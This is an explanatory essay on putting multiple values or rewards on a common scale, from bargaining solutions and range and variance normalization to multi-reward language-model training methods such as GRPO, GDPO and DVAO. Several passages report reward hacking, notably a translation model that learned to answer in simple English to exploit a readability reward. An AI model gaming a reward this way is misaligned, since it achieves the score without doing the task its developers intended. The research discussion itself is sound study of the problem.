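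Nash also allowed gambles. With E as the default, the largest product comes from giving reply A with probability 5/9 and reply B with probability 4/9, for an expected gain of 5/9 on honesty and 5 on helpfulness. If we divide each value by its own gain, r is (5/9)/5 = 1/9, which is the ratio at which A and B tie in a weighted sum. More generally, if all gambles are available, the Nash solution also maximizes a sum in which each value's unit is its gain over the default, so the Nash product determines the units and the choice together.

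With these units, a value that has gained little gets more influence per point, because its unit is small. The commenter who proposed the dollar rule had hoped for the same effect from another rule, measuring from the actual outcome to the best one. But a value that is doing badly is far from its best outcome, so that rule gives it a large unit and less influence. The commenter called this a sign error, and noted that measuring from a default to the actual outcome, as Nash does, avoids it.

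### Willingness to pay

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) treats many of these rules as versions of one game with two outcomes. A player represents each value and can give up some of that value's utility to switch from one outcome to the other. The most the player would give up becomes the unit for that value. The rules differ only in which outcomes the player switches between. The random dictator and the shared comparison fit the same pattern.

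| Rule | Switch from | Switch to | r for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The value's worst enemy decides | The value decides | 0.100 |
| Mean to best | A random policy | The value decides | 0.079 |
| Worst to mean | The value's worst enemy decides | A random policy | 0.167 |
| Mean absolute difference | The worse of two random options | The better one | 0.143 |
| Random dictator | A randomly chosen value decides | The value decides | 0.111 |
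| Default to best, with E as default | The default | The value decides | 0.100 |
| Shared comparison, from E to A | The worse side of the comparison | The better side | 1.000 |

The "worst enemy" is an agent that tries to make the value's score as low as possible. Armstrong calls the default-to-best rule the mutual worth bargaining solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another bargaining rule, uses similar units but maximizes the smallest normalized gain instead of the sum. With E as the default and gambles allowed, the adviser would then give reply A with probability 10/19. Variance normalization and the Nash product don't fit the framework, which Armstrong attributes to their dependence on the square of the utility.

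A reader asked what it means to pay utility. Another answered that a value pays by accepting something bad outside the game in exchange for a better outcome within it. This makes the idea coherent but doesn't make the payments comparable. If honesty's payment is measured in honesty and helpfulness's in helpfulness, we still have to stipulate that the two maximum payments are equal. If both are measured in money or effort, they have a common currency, but this is the dollar rule again. The framework is more useful for judging which switch is relevant to an agent. An adviser whose values compete for control might care about the switch from a random dictator, but it is hard to see why it should care what a sworn enemy of helpfulness would do.

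### Reference answers for language models

Engineers use a related idea when they train language models on human preferences. They usually train a reward model first, which is a network that scores answers, using pairs of answers that people have compared. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′:

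P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. The formula fixes the unit, because a one-point advantage always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, therefore have something like a common scale. But this scale measures how reliably people prefer one answer, and a preference can be reliable without being important. The formula also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

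Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, measured each score from that of a reference answer to the same prompt. They called an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. Their aim was to make the language model produce the answers it would have given anyway, but with the good ones more likely. Standard training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e raised to its reward (divided by the strength of the penalty). To multiply by the probability that the answer is good, the reward must be the logarithm of that probability:

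u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(reference))

Adding such rewards for several properties gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgements about the properties are independent for a given answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to almost the same total. After the transformation, the first answer has the higher total, because its chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81%, compared with about 45% for the second.

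This transformation flattens high scores, so it is not positive affine, and it changes preferences between gambles, which normalization is supposed to preserve. Wang and colleagues wanted that change because they didn't think Bradley–Terry scores were utilities. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by 10 under the raw score, but only by 1.01 under the transformed one.

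As with other benchmarks, the choice depends on the reference. If we treat the adviser's numbers as reward-model scores and use E as the reference answer, A has a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 of being good on both counts, and B has 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50. With D as the reference, A drops to 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.37 and B stays at 0.50, so the choice switches from A to B. Wang and colleagues don't weight the transformed rewards, and note that the references play a similar role to weights. If the reference for one property is lower, answers soon count as good enough on that property, so training concentrates on the other.

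The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their method with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. A larger model judged how often an answer beat the original model's median answer on both properties. The sum of transformed scores did better, both in reinforcement learning and when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score changed nothing on its own, and flattening the scores without subtracting it made the results worse.

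Simple sampling gives a model little opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward models, so its success suggests that the way of combining the scores mattered in itself. But the test counted an answer as a win only if it did well on both properties, which is what the transformed sum was designed to achieve. A developer who would accept slightly more harm for much more help might prefer the raw sum.

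In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later dropped the logarithm and used σ(r(y) − r(reference)) as the reward, averaged over one or more reference answers. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with a single reward model and measured how often another language model preferred its answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. The win rate was 70.8% with their method, 47.6% with the method of Wang and colleagues, and 0.1% with raw scores. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, but rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation gave 0.03%.

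These figures reflect training stability with one reward, so they don't show which rule best balances two values. Fu and colleagues report that their method does little for the best checkpoint in a training run and mainly helps performance hold up for longer. Dropping the logarithm would matter when adding several such rewards. With E as the reference, A would total 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46 and B would total 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50, so the adviser would go back to choosing the useful falsehood.

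## Which options the scale is computed over

The range, mean and variance of each component utility depend on the option set. Adding or removing options can therefore change the units, which may change the agent's choice even if it would never pick the options added or removed.

### Two changes to the adviser's list

Suppose we add a sixth reply, F, to the adviser's five. F is a blatant falsehood that scores −1 on honesty and 0 on helpfulness. The adviser would never give it, because E scores the same on helpfulness and higher on honesty. But F doubles the range of honesty from 1 to 2, so range normalization halves the weight of each point of honesty, and the adviser switches from the truthful reply A to the useful falsehood B.

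If we replace F with a copy of B, such as the same falsehood with a comma moved, the adviser switches the other way under variance normalization.

| Rule and option set | Unit for honesty | Unit for helpfulness | r | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, original five | 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Range, with F | 2 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Variance, original five | 0.490 | 3.826 | 0.128 | 2.30 | 2.61 |
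| Variance, with a copy of B | 0.471 | 4.497 | 0.105 | 2.34 | 2.22 |

F only has to be slightly more dishonest than the replies that are already false, because any useless reply with an honesty score below −1/9 has the same effect on the choice.

Copying B makes it lose to A. Only one of the five original replies was very helpful. With the copy, two of six are, which raises the standard deviation of helpfulness by about 18% and lowers that of honesty by about 4%. More copies of B lower r further, so they never restore B to first place. Copying A instead widens B's lead. The mean absolute difference, the median rule and worst-to-mean scaling also switch from B to A when we copy B. The copy doesn't change the range.

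### How many options are there?

The range of a single list depends only on which options are on it. A mean or a variance also depends on the probability of each option. The calculations above gave every reply the same probability, so a useful falsehood that appeared twice was twice as likely as any other reply. If we instead give the two versions of B a probability of 1/10 each and the other four replies 1/5 each, the standard deviations return to their original values and B wins again.

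This repair requires someone to decide which options count as the same. Replies that score exactly the same on every value are easy to merge. But a near copy of B that scores 9.99 on helpfulness would count as a separate reply and tip the choice to A, just as an unmerged exact copy does. A real adviser can word the same advice in millions of ways, so the probabilities have a large effect on the scale.

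*Best utility normalisation method to date?* includes other cases where it is unclear how to count. If a random policy types random characters, should it select options with shorter commands more often? If one option leads to 20 further choices and another leads to none, we could count 21 equally likely results, or we could make the second option as likely as the other 20 results together. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong suggests that a policy's probability might depend on its complexity. He uses equal probabilities if no better distribution is available and the number of policies is finite.

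A commenter there pointed out that an agent often can't consider every possible policy, and that an adversary who controls the list of policies it considers could exploit it. (Someone who wanted a useful falsehood from the range-normalizing adviser would only have to put F on its list.) The commenter therefore wanted a rule that works with a random sample of policies, and thought some form of variance normalization was probably best.

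One of an agent's 1,000 plans leaves it with nothing, another leaves it with £100,000, and the rest leave it with between £49,000 and £51,000. A random sample of 50 plans misses both extremes about 90% of the time. The range in such a sample is just under £2,000 instead of £100,000, so it is roughly 50 times too small. The standard deviation is less distorted, but at about £577 instead of £2,309 it is still four times too small.

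The random dictator can also supply the probabilities for a mean or a variance. If honesty's tie between A and C is broken in favour of A, the two values' favourites, A and B, each get a probability of 1/2 and every other reply gets zero. Variance normalization then makes A and B tie exactly, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

### Narrow and broad normalization

Narrow normalization rescales the values for each decision, using only the options available at the time. Broad normalization uses one scale for all the decisions the agent might face. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's principle is narrow, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the broad approach.

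One argument against narrow normalization is that it can lead to cycles. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of theories S and T, and the theories rate three options, X, Y and Z, as follows:

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, any narrow rule of the kinds discussed so far turns the choice into a vote weighted by credence, as Lockhart's principle does:

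- **X or Y:** R and T prefer Y, so Y wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- **Y or Z:** R and S prefer Z, so Z wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- **Z or X:** S and T prefer X, so X wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The person therefore chooses Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. If she starts with X and somebody charges her a small fee for each exchange, she could pay three times and end up with X again.

The last choice goes wrong because S and T each prefer X by only 1 point, while R prefers Z by 2. Each theory gives the three options the scores 0, 1 and 2, so the theories need no rescaling relative to each other here. With one fixed scale, Z beats X by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, and there is no cycle. Sepielli had made a similar objection to Lockhart's principle, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord extended it to every narrow rule based on statistics such as the range or variance. They consider it a reason to reject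 narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one.

An agent with only two values can't have this problem. If one value has more weight, it decides every choice between two options, and the other value only breaks ties. That is also a problem, and it leads to the three philosophers' more important argument, as they see it, that the stakes of a decision should be able to differ from one value to another. Whether to tell a particular lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and narrow normalization rules out this difference.

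Suppose the adviser faces two decisions, each between a truthful reply and a false one that scores 1 point lower on honesty. The false reply is 9 points more helpful in the first decision and 0.1 points more helpful in the second. Narrow normalization treats these decisions identically, so the adviser tells the truth both times if honesty has slightly more than half the weight and lies both times if it has slightly less.

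A broad version of range normalization can use each value's average range over the two decisions. If the decisions are equally likely, the unit for helpfulness is (9 + 0.1)/2 = 4.55 and the unit for honesty is 1. Lying gains 9/4.55 = 1.98 units of helpfulness in the first decision and 0.02 in the second, and loses 1 unit of honesty each time. With equal weights, the adviser lies only when the lie is very useful.

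### A fixed prior

The broad approach requires knowing how likely each decision is. If only one decision in a hundred is of the first kind, the unit for helpfulness falls to 0.189 and the useful falsehood gains almost 48 units. We would then have to give honesty about 98% of the weight to prevent the lie. Even the range depends on these probabilities if we average it over decisions.

Sepielli suggested using the set of all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this, partly because on many moral views the value of an option depends on which alternatives are available. They instead take the expected range or variance over the sets of options that the person might face. The probabilities come from her fundamental prior, which is her degrees of belief before she has any evidence. These probabilities never change, so the scale doesn't either. Views of probability differ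 on whether her prior is simply a fact about her psychology or is restricted by principles of rationality.

If an agent used her current beliefs to compute the scale, it would shift whenever she learned something or made a decision. Whether that matters depends partly on the aim of normalization. If the aim is to capture a true comparison between two theories, the scale shouldn't change because somebody has learned which options are available. The three philosophers also expect trouble with plans, because the agent might have to choose one option while knowing that the new scale would then make her wish she had chosen another.

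A broad scale is hard to use. A person deciding whether to tell a lie can easily compare the two or three things she could say, but she rarely knows where they fall among all the options she might ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they want a standard for what it is right to do under moral uncertainty, and they leave open which procedure people should follow in practice.

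This defence is less useful to someone building an agent that adds up its values, because she needs a procedure. But her task may also be easier, because if the agent already has raw scores for each value, the broad approach requires only one more number per value, the unit. She could estimate it once from a sample of decisions, though the estimate would be only as good as the sample.

### Armstrong's table of properties

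Armstrong computes the scale over whole policies because policies are what an agent really controls. This gives the agent one scale for all its future decisions. Under all five rules he compared, each policy's total changes smoothly as the weights change, although the best policy can change abruptly. The rules differ on three other properties.

| Rule | Treats a value and its opposite alike | Unaffected by duplicated options | Unaffected by indistinguishable choices |
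|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to best | No | No | Yes |
| Worst to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

The first property is symmetry under negation. Mean-to-best and worst-to-mean scaling lack it, so helpfulness and unhelpfulness did not cancel out under them. Variance normalization violated the second property when we copied B.

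The third concerns details that make no difference to any of the agent's values. Suppose the adviser will hear from one of two clients, with equal probability. The first client's question has two equally honest replies, which score 0 and 4 on helpfulness. The second client's question has the original five replies. A policy selects a reply for each client, so there are 2 × 5 = 10 policies. Their expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.245 for honesty and 2.159 for helpfulness. That makes r about 0.113, just above 1/9, so the adviser gives the second client the useful falsehood.

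Now suppose the second client is equally likely to write in blue or black ink. The adviser doesn't care about the colour, but a policy can specify a different reply for each, so there are 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 policies. The standard deviations fall to 0.173 and 1.682, r falls to 0.103, and the adviser tells the truth whichever colour the client uses.

The standard deviations fall because a policy's score is an average over situations, and an average of several separate choices usually varies less than a single choice. The standard deviation for honesty falls more because honesty is at stake only with the second client. The range stays the same, since the best policy still gives the best reply in every situation and the worst policy still gives the worst. The mean also stays the same, so mean-to-best and worst-to-mean scaling pass too.

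Armstrong calls this failure a big worry for variance normalization and the mean absolute difference. The world is full of irrelevant details, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected, and an agent can't leave them out if they affect its scale. With 100 equally likely shades of ink, r would fall to 0.024, and honesty would easily determine what the adviser tells the second client.

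However, this objection applies to the variance over whole policies. The broad version that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer averages the variance within each decision over all decisions. Splitting the second client's decision into two identical ones, each with half the probability, doesn't change that average, so r stays at 0.113 with any number of inks. Duplicating options within a decision can still change the variance in their version.

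Range normalization has all three properties, which surprised Armstrong because he considers it the crudest of the five rules. He still prefers mean-to-best scaling, which fits his view of an agent's job, and he can't see why the worst possible outcome should matter. He also suspects that a scale based on the worst outcome encourages extortion. The adviser's reply F suggests how this could work. A credible threat to bring about an outcome that scores very badly on one value would widen that value's range and so reduce its influence on ordinary choices. Armstrong says the project failed in a sense, because no rule was better than the others in every way.

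The number of properties that range normalization satisfies is a weak argument for it. The rule passes the test for duplicated options because it doesn't depend on how many options have each score, but for the same reason it forbids Sophie to lie to the murderer. Any rule that avoids Sophie's problem by depending on how common each score is must count options somehow, so people can dispute what counts as one option. Armstrong's later random-dictator rule is unaffected by irrelevant details as well as duplicates.

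### When to set the scale

The available options and their expected scores change as an agent learns and acts, so when it sets the scale also matters. Suppose an agent cares equally about the number of happy lives in the universe and about its neighbours. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe can support 10²⁰ lives and a 99% chance that it can support only 10¹⁰. It could fill the universe by devoting all its effort to creating lives, or give its neighbours a benefit of 1 by devoting all its effort to them.

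If the agent normalizes by range before it learns the size of the universe, the unit for lives is about 10¹⁸ and the unit for neighbours is 1. Creating lives is then worth 100 units in a large universe, so the agent ignores its neighbours, and about 10⁻⁸ units in a small one, so it ignores the lives. If the agent normalizes again after learning the size, each value has 1 unit at stake in either case. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong suggests a separate unit for each possible size, which has the same effect.

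Renormalizing can make the agent do worse by both values, even though it looks fairer. Since the two uses of effort tie after renormalization, suppose the agent divides its effort evenly whatever it learns. In advance, it can expect to create about 5 × 10¹⁷ lives and give its neighbours a benefit of 0.5. With units fixed in advance, it can expect about 10¹⁸ lives and a benefit of 0.99, almost twice as much of each, because it puts its effort into whichever value it can promote more in the situation it faces. Gustafsson found the same fault in narrow normalization, but here new information about the world causes it.

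An agent that keeps renormalizing may also be unable to finish what it starts. For example, an agent might have two values. Today's actions can move the first from 0 to 1, but after today nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The second rises from 0 to 1 only if the agent does the same exercise every day for ten years. Today, both values have a range of 1. If the agent does its exercise and renormalizes in two days' time, the first value's range will be 10⁻¹⁰, so a given change in that value will count ten billion times as much as it does today. If the first value has 60% of the weight, the agent will skip a day's exercise to gain the last 10⁻¹⁰, and lose the whole benefit of the ten-year plan. An agent that foresees this has no reason to begin the exercises.

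Fixing the scale once avoids these problems, but the agent must then choose when to fix it. An agent that first sets its scale in two days' time will also put the tiny remainder of the first value ahead of the ten-year plan, and it will do so consistently for the next ten years. Using a fundamental prior amounts to setting the scale at an imaginary moment before the agent knew anything. That is less arbitrary than picking an actual date, but the scale still depends on probabilities that the agent no longer believes. If the universe turns out to be small, the agent in the earlier example will disregard happy lives almost completely, even though they have half the weight, and its only justification will be a large universe that it now knows doesn't exist.

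Fixing a scale also commits the agent to whatever method it understood at the time. One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving each of two theories half of the resources for now and postponing most of the negotiation until people better understand how to combine values. But some agreements are possible only in advance. Before the agent learns the size of the universe, both of its values do better than under an even split if it plans to devote all its effort to lives if the universe is large and to its neighbours if it is small. Once it learns the size, one of the values would always do better under the even split.

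## Normalizing several rewards during training

Engineers who train a language model on several rewards at once also need a common scale. A reward for correct answers might run from −3 to 3 and a reward for correct formatting from 0 to 1, and the training algorithm has to combine them into one number per answer. These rewards are scores that a program or another model assigns to the answers during training, not the trained model's own values, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers can measure what happens here when one reward has larger numbers than another.

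A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16, and each answer receives a reward R. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the adjustment is larger the further the advantage is from zero. When there are several rewards, engineers usually compute their weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, and then normalize the total.

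Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁(R₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂(R₂ − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the first reward over the answers in the group. A final step normalizes the sums across the batch, the set of prompts the model trains on together, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the same formula without the final step a few months earlier.

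### Two answers

Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt, and there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (These algorithms divide by one less than the number of answers when they compute a variance.) If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Their distances from the mean double, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

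| First answer earns | Second answer earns | GRPO | GDPO, before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Neither reward | Both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| One reward | The other reward | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO distinguishes the first two cases because each reward on which the answers differ contributes 0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that achieves both aims should produce a stronger signal than one that achieves only one. They also claim that GDPO can produce a signal where GRPO treats the answers as tied, as when three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. In this example, however, the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

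In this example, both methods always favour the same answer. They differ only in how strongly one prompt influences training compared with another. We need rewards with different spreads to see how the methods trade off rewards differently.

### The weights that training follows

Suppose the adviser is a language model in training, and its five possible replies are the group of answers it has just written. Honesty and helpfulness are now rewards with equal weight.

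| Reply | Honesty | Helpfulness | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GDPO, before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (truthful, slightly useful) | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| B (false, very useful) | 0 | 10 | 1.76 | 1.05 |
| C (truthful, useless) | 1 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.53 |
| D (false, slightly useful) | 0 | 1 | −0.44 | −1.06 |
| E (false, useless) | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.29 |

GRPO makes only the useful falsehood B more likely. B's score of 10 raises the average total to 2.8, so GRPO makes A less likely, even though A is truthful and more useful than C or E. GDPO also favours B most, but it makes both truthful replies more likely too.

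The formulas explain the difference. The means are constants, so they don't affect how the rewards trade off. Without them, the GDPO advantage is

(w₁/σ₁)·R₁ + (w₂/σ₂)·R₂ + …

and the GRPO advantage is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, divided by the standard deviation of the total. GRPO divides all the rewards by the same number, so it leaves the ratios between the raw weights unchanged. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation. It is therefore variance normalization in its narrow form, with the model's sampled answers as the option set.

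In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding result for training, that a GDPO update on average moves the model towards a higher expected sum of raw rewards, each weighted by w/σ. The proof treats the means and standard deviations as constants and leaves out details such as the penalty for drifting from the original model. Because σ differs between prompts, so do the relative weights of the rewards. GDPO's final step doesn't change these relative weights, because it rescales the combined advantages and not the separate rewards.

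A reward that hardly varies on a prompt therefore gets a large weight there. Suppose two answers score 7.00 and 7.01 for helpfulness, and 1 and 0 for honesty. After separate normalization, each reward adds 0.71 to the answer it favours and subtracts 0.71 from the other, so the dishonest answer ties with the honest one by being 0.01 points more helpful. If the scoring model is only accurate to within a tenth of a point, that difference in helpfulness may be noise, but GDPO gives it the same influence as a difference of 7 points. GRPO would favour the honest answer, whose total is 0.99 higher.

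GDPO partly limits this amplification. A reward that is the same for every answer in the group contributes nothing, and the software adds a small constant to σ to keep the weight finite. Olaleye and colleagues point out that the problem mainly affects continuous rewards. If a reward can only be 0 or 1 and there are four answers, its standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four get the same reward.

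Larger groups allow more variation. If 8 of 16 answers are honest, the standard deviation is 0.52, and an honest answer gains about 1.9 more from the honesty reward than a dishonest one. If 15 of the 16 are honest, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the gap is 4. Variance normalization generally gives rare categories extra weight, but here the weight depends on the model's current behaviour, so a lie counts for more once the model rarely lies.

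Engineers can reduce these swings by computing each reward's standard deviation over the whole batch. Each reward is then scaled the same way for every prompt in the batch, so a single prompt with nearly identical scores has little effect. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, where they trained image generators on three rewards: how much people like an image, whether it contains what the prompt asked for, and whether it avoids unwanted additions. They gave every reward a weight of 1, but on prompts that leave room for creative choices, they switched off the third reward.

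### When one reward dominates

Ichihara and colleagues proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward separately before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

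They then trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured the accuracy of the translation, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually to answer in simple English instead. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. With separate normalization, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy rose to 0.66, but the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

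The same thing happened in translation into Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and separate normalization lowered it to 5.6%.

Two further tests show that remedies other than separate normalization within each group also worked. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for outputs that weren't in Chinese, the share of such outputs under GRPO dropped to 1.2%, and the judge preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for separate normalization. The readability reward had a loophole, and GRPO's scale increased the incentive to exploit it. In the other test, on Japanese, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once from an older set of translations and kept them fixed. This also prevented the failure, and they concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing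 it for each group. But the statistics differed between sets of text, and a scale estimated on one set could make training on another unstable.

*Two is better than one* measured how much one reward dominated another in the training signal. It trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics without an answer key, rewarding a model for agreement, meaning that many of its sampled answers reached the same result, and for confidence in the words it wrote. Agreement ranged from 0 to 1, while confidence had a different scale and varied more. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, confidence pushed on the probabilities of the model's words 10 to 20 times as hard as agreement did, which is the source of the roughly tenfold imbalance already mentioned. When they normalized each reward separately, agreement pushed slightly harder than confidence.

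This mattered because confidence works poorly as the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on confidence repeated a short template and solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. With both rewards and a safeguard against this collapse, the model solved 67.2% of the problems after 280 steps when the rewards were normalized separately, and 46.5% when they were added before normalization. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but measurements of the training signal support the explanation.

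A large variance can also come from noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a simple task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards were higher on average for the same actions, but their random noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed to learn from the two less noisy rewards because the noisiest one dominated the total. Normalizing each reward separately helped here by shrinking the noise, whereas in the example with 7.00 and 7.01 it magnified the noise. An engineer can't tell from the standard deviation alone which effect normalization is having.

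### GDPO's own results

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on more ordinary tasks. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call software tools. It received a reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of its calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the right format. In another, two DeepSeek-R1 models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They received two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The AIME problems in the table come from a difficult American mathematics competition.

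| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy of tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B: AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B: AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

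GDPO did better on both aims in every comparison in the table, though neither method raised AIME accuracy above its original level. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs.

These gains are not clear evidence that GDPO corrected a mismatch of scale. In the mathematics task, both rewards already ran from 0 to 1. In the tool-calling task, shifting influence from correctness to format should have improved format and harmed correctness, but both improved. Finer distinctions between answers, or steadier training, may explain more of the gain. GRPO's accuracy on the mathematics task began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

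Skipping the division by the standard deviation preserves the distinction between earning one reward and earning both, since the two-answer cases then give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as under GRPO, but it never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

Putting the rewards on a common scale also did not ensure that the weights controlled the outcome. Liu and colleagues wanted the 7-billion-parameter model to prioritize correctness over length, so they reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On AIME, the share of answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. It rose clearly only when they reduced the weight to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier to learn than solving a competition problem, so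 the model learned brevity first even when its weight was lower.

They had more success when they changed the reward itself so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight of this new reward also had more predictable effects. A weight sets how much a point of reward is worth, but the result of training also depends on how easily the model can earn that point.

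### Variance as information

Separate normalization treats a large variance as an accident of scale. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take the opposite view. They regard a reward with a high variance as a strong learning signal and one with a low variance as mostly noise. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, first normalizes each reward separately and then multiplies it by a new weight that is proportional to wσ:

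wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

The σ in this weight cancels the σ that normalization divided by. The advantage becomes

A = [w₁(R₁ − μ₁) + w₂(R₂ − μ₂) + …] / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

DVAO uses the same numerator as GRPO, so it trades the rewards off at their raw weights. Its divisor is larger than GRPO's unless the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, so DVAO makes smaller adjustments when they conflict.

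Suppose two rewards each have a weight of 1/2, and one answer scores 1 point higher on the first reward while the other scores 0.8 higher on the second. The weighted totals differ by only 0.1, but GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, as if one were clearly better. DVAO gives 0.08 and −0.08. Separate normalization gives 0 and 0, because the two rewards contribute equal amounts in opposite directions.

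Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve mathematics problems accurately and briefly, and averaged its results over five sets of problems. Accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% when they added the rewards before normalizing them, and 42.2% with DVAO. With GDPO it was only 13.4%, although 97.8% of the answers were within the length limit. On tool calling, GDPO was slightly more accurate than adding the rewards first for both models they tested, and DVAO was more accurate still.

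The 13.4% seems to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, but GDPO's final step across the batch probably caused it, rather than the separate normalization of rewards. When Jiang and colleagues normalized the rewards separately but left out this step, accuracy was 38.8%, almost the same as when they added the rewards first. Liu and colleagues had credited the final step with preventing occasional training failures. The two teams used different models and settings, so neither set of results establishes which method is more reliable.

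DVAO uses the same exchange rate between rewards as adding them before normalizing, so its gain over that method must come from the size of the adjustments. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to balancing the rewards may therefore come from more stable training.

### Preserving the ratios

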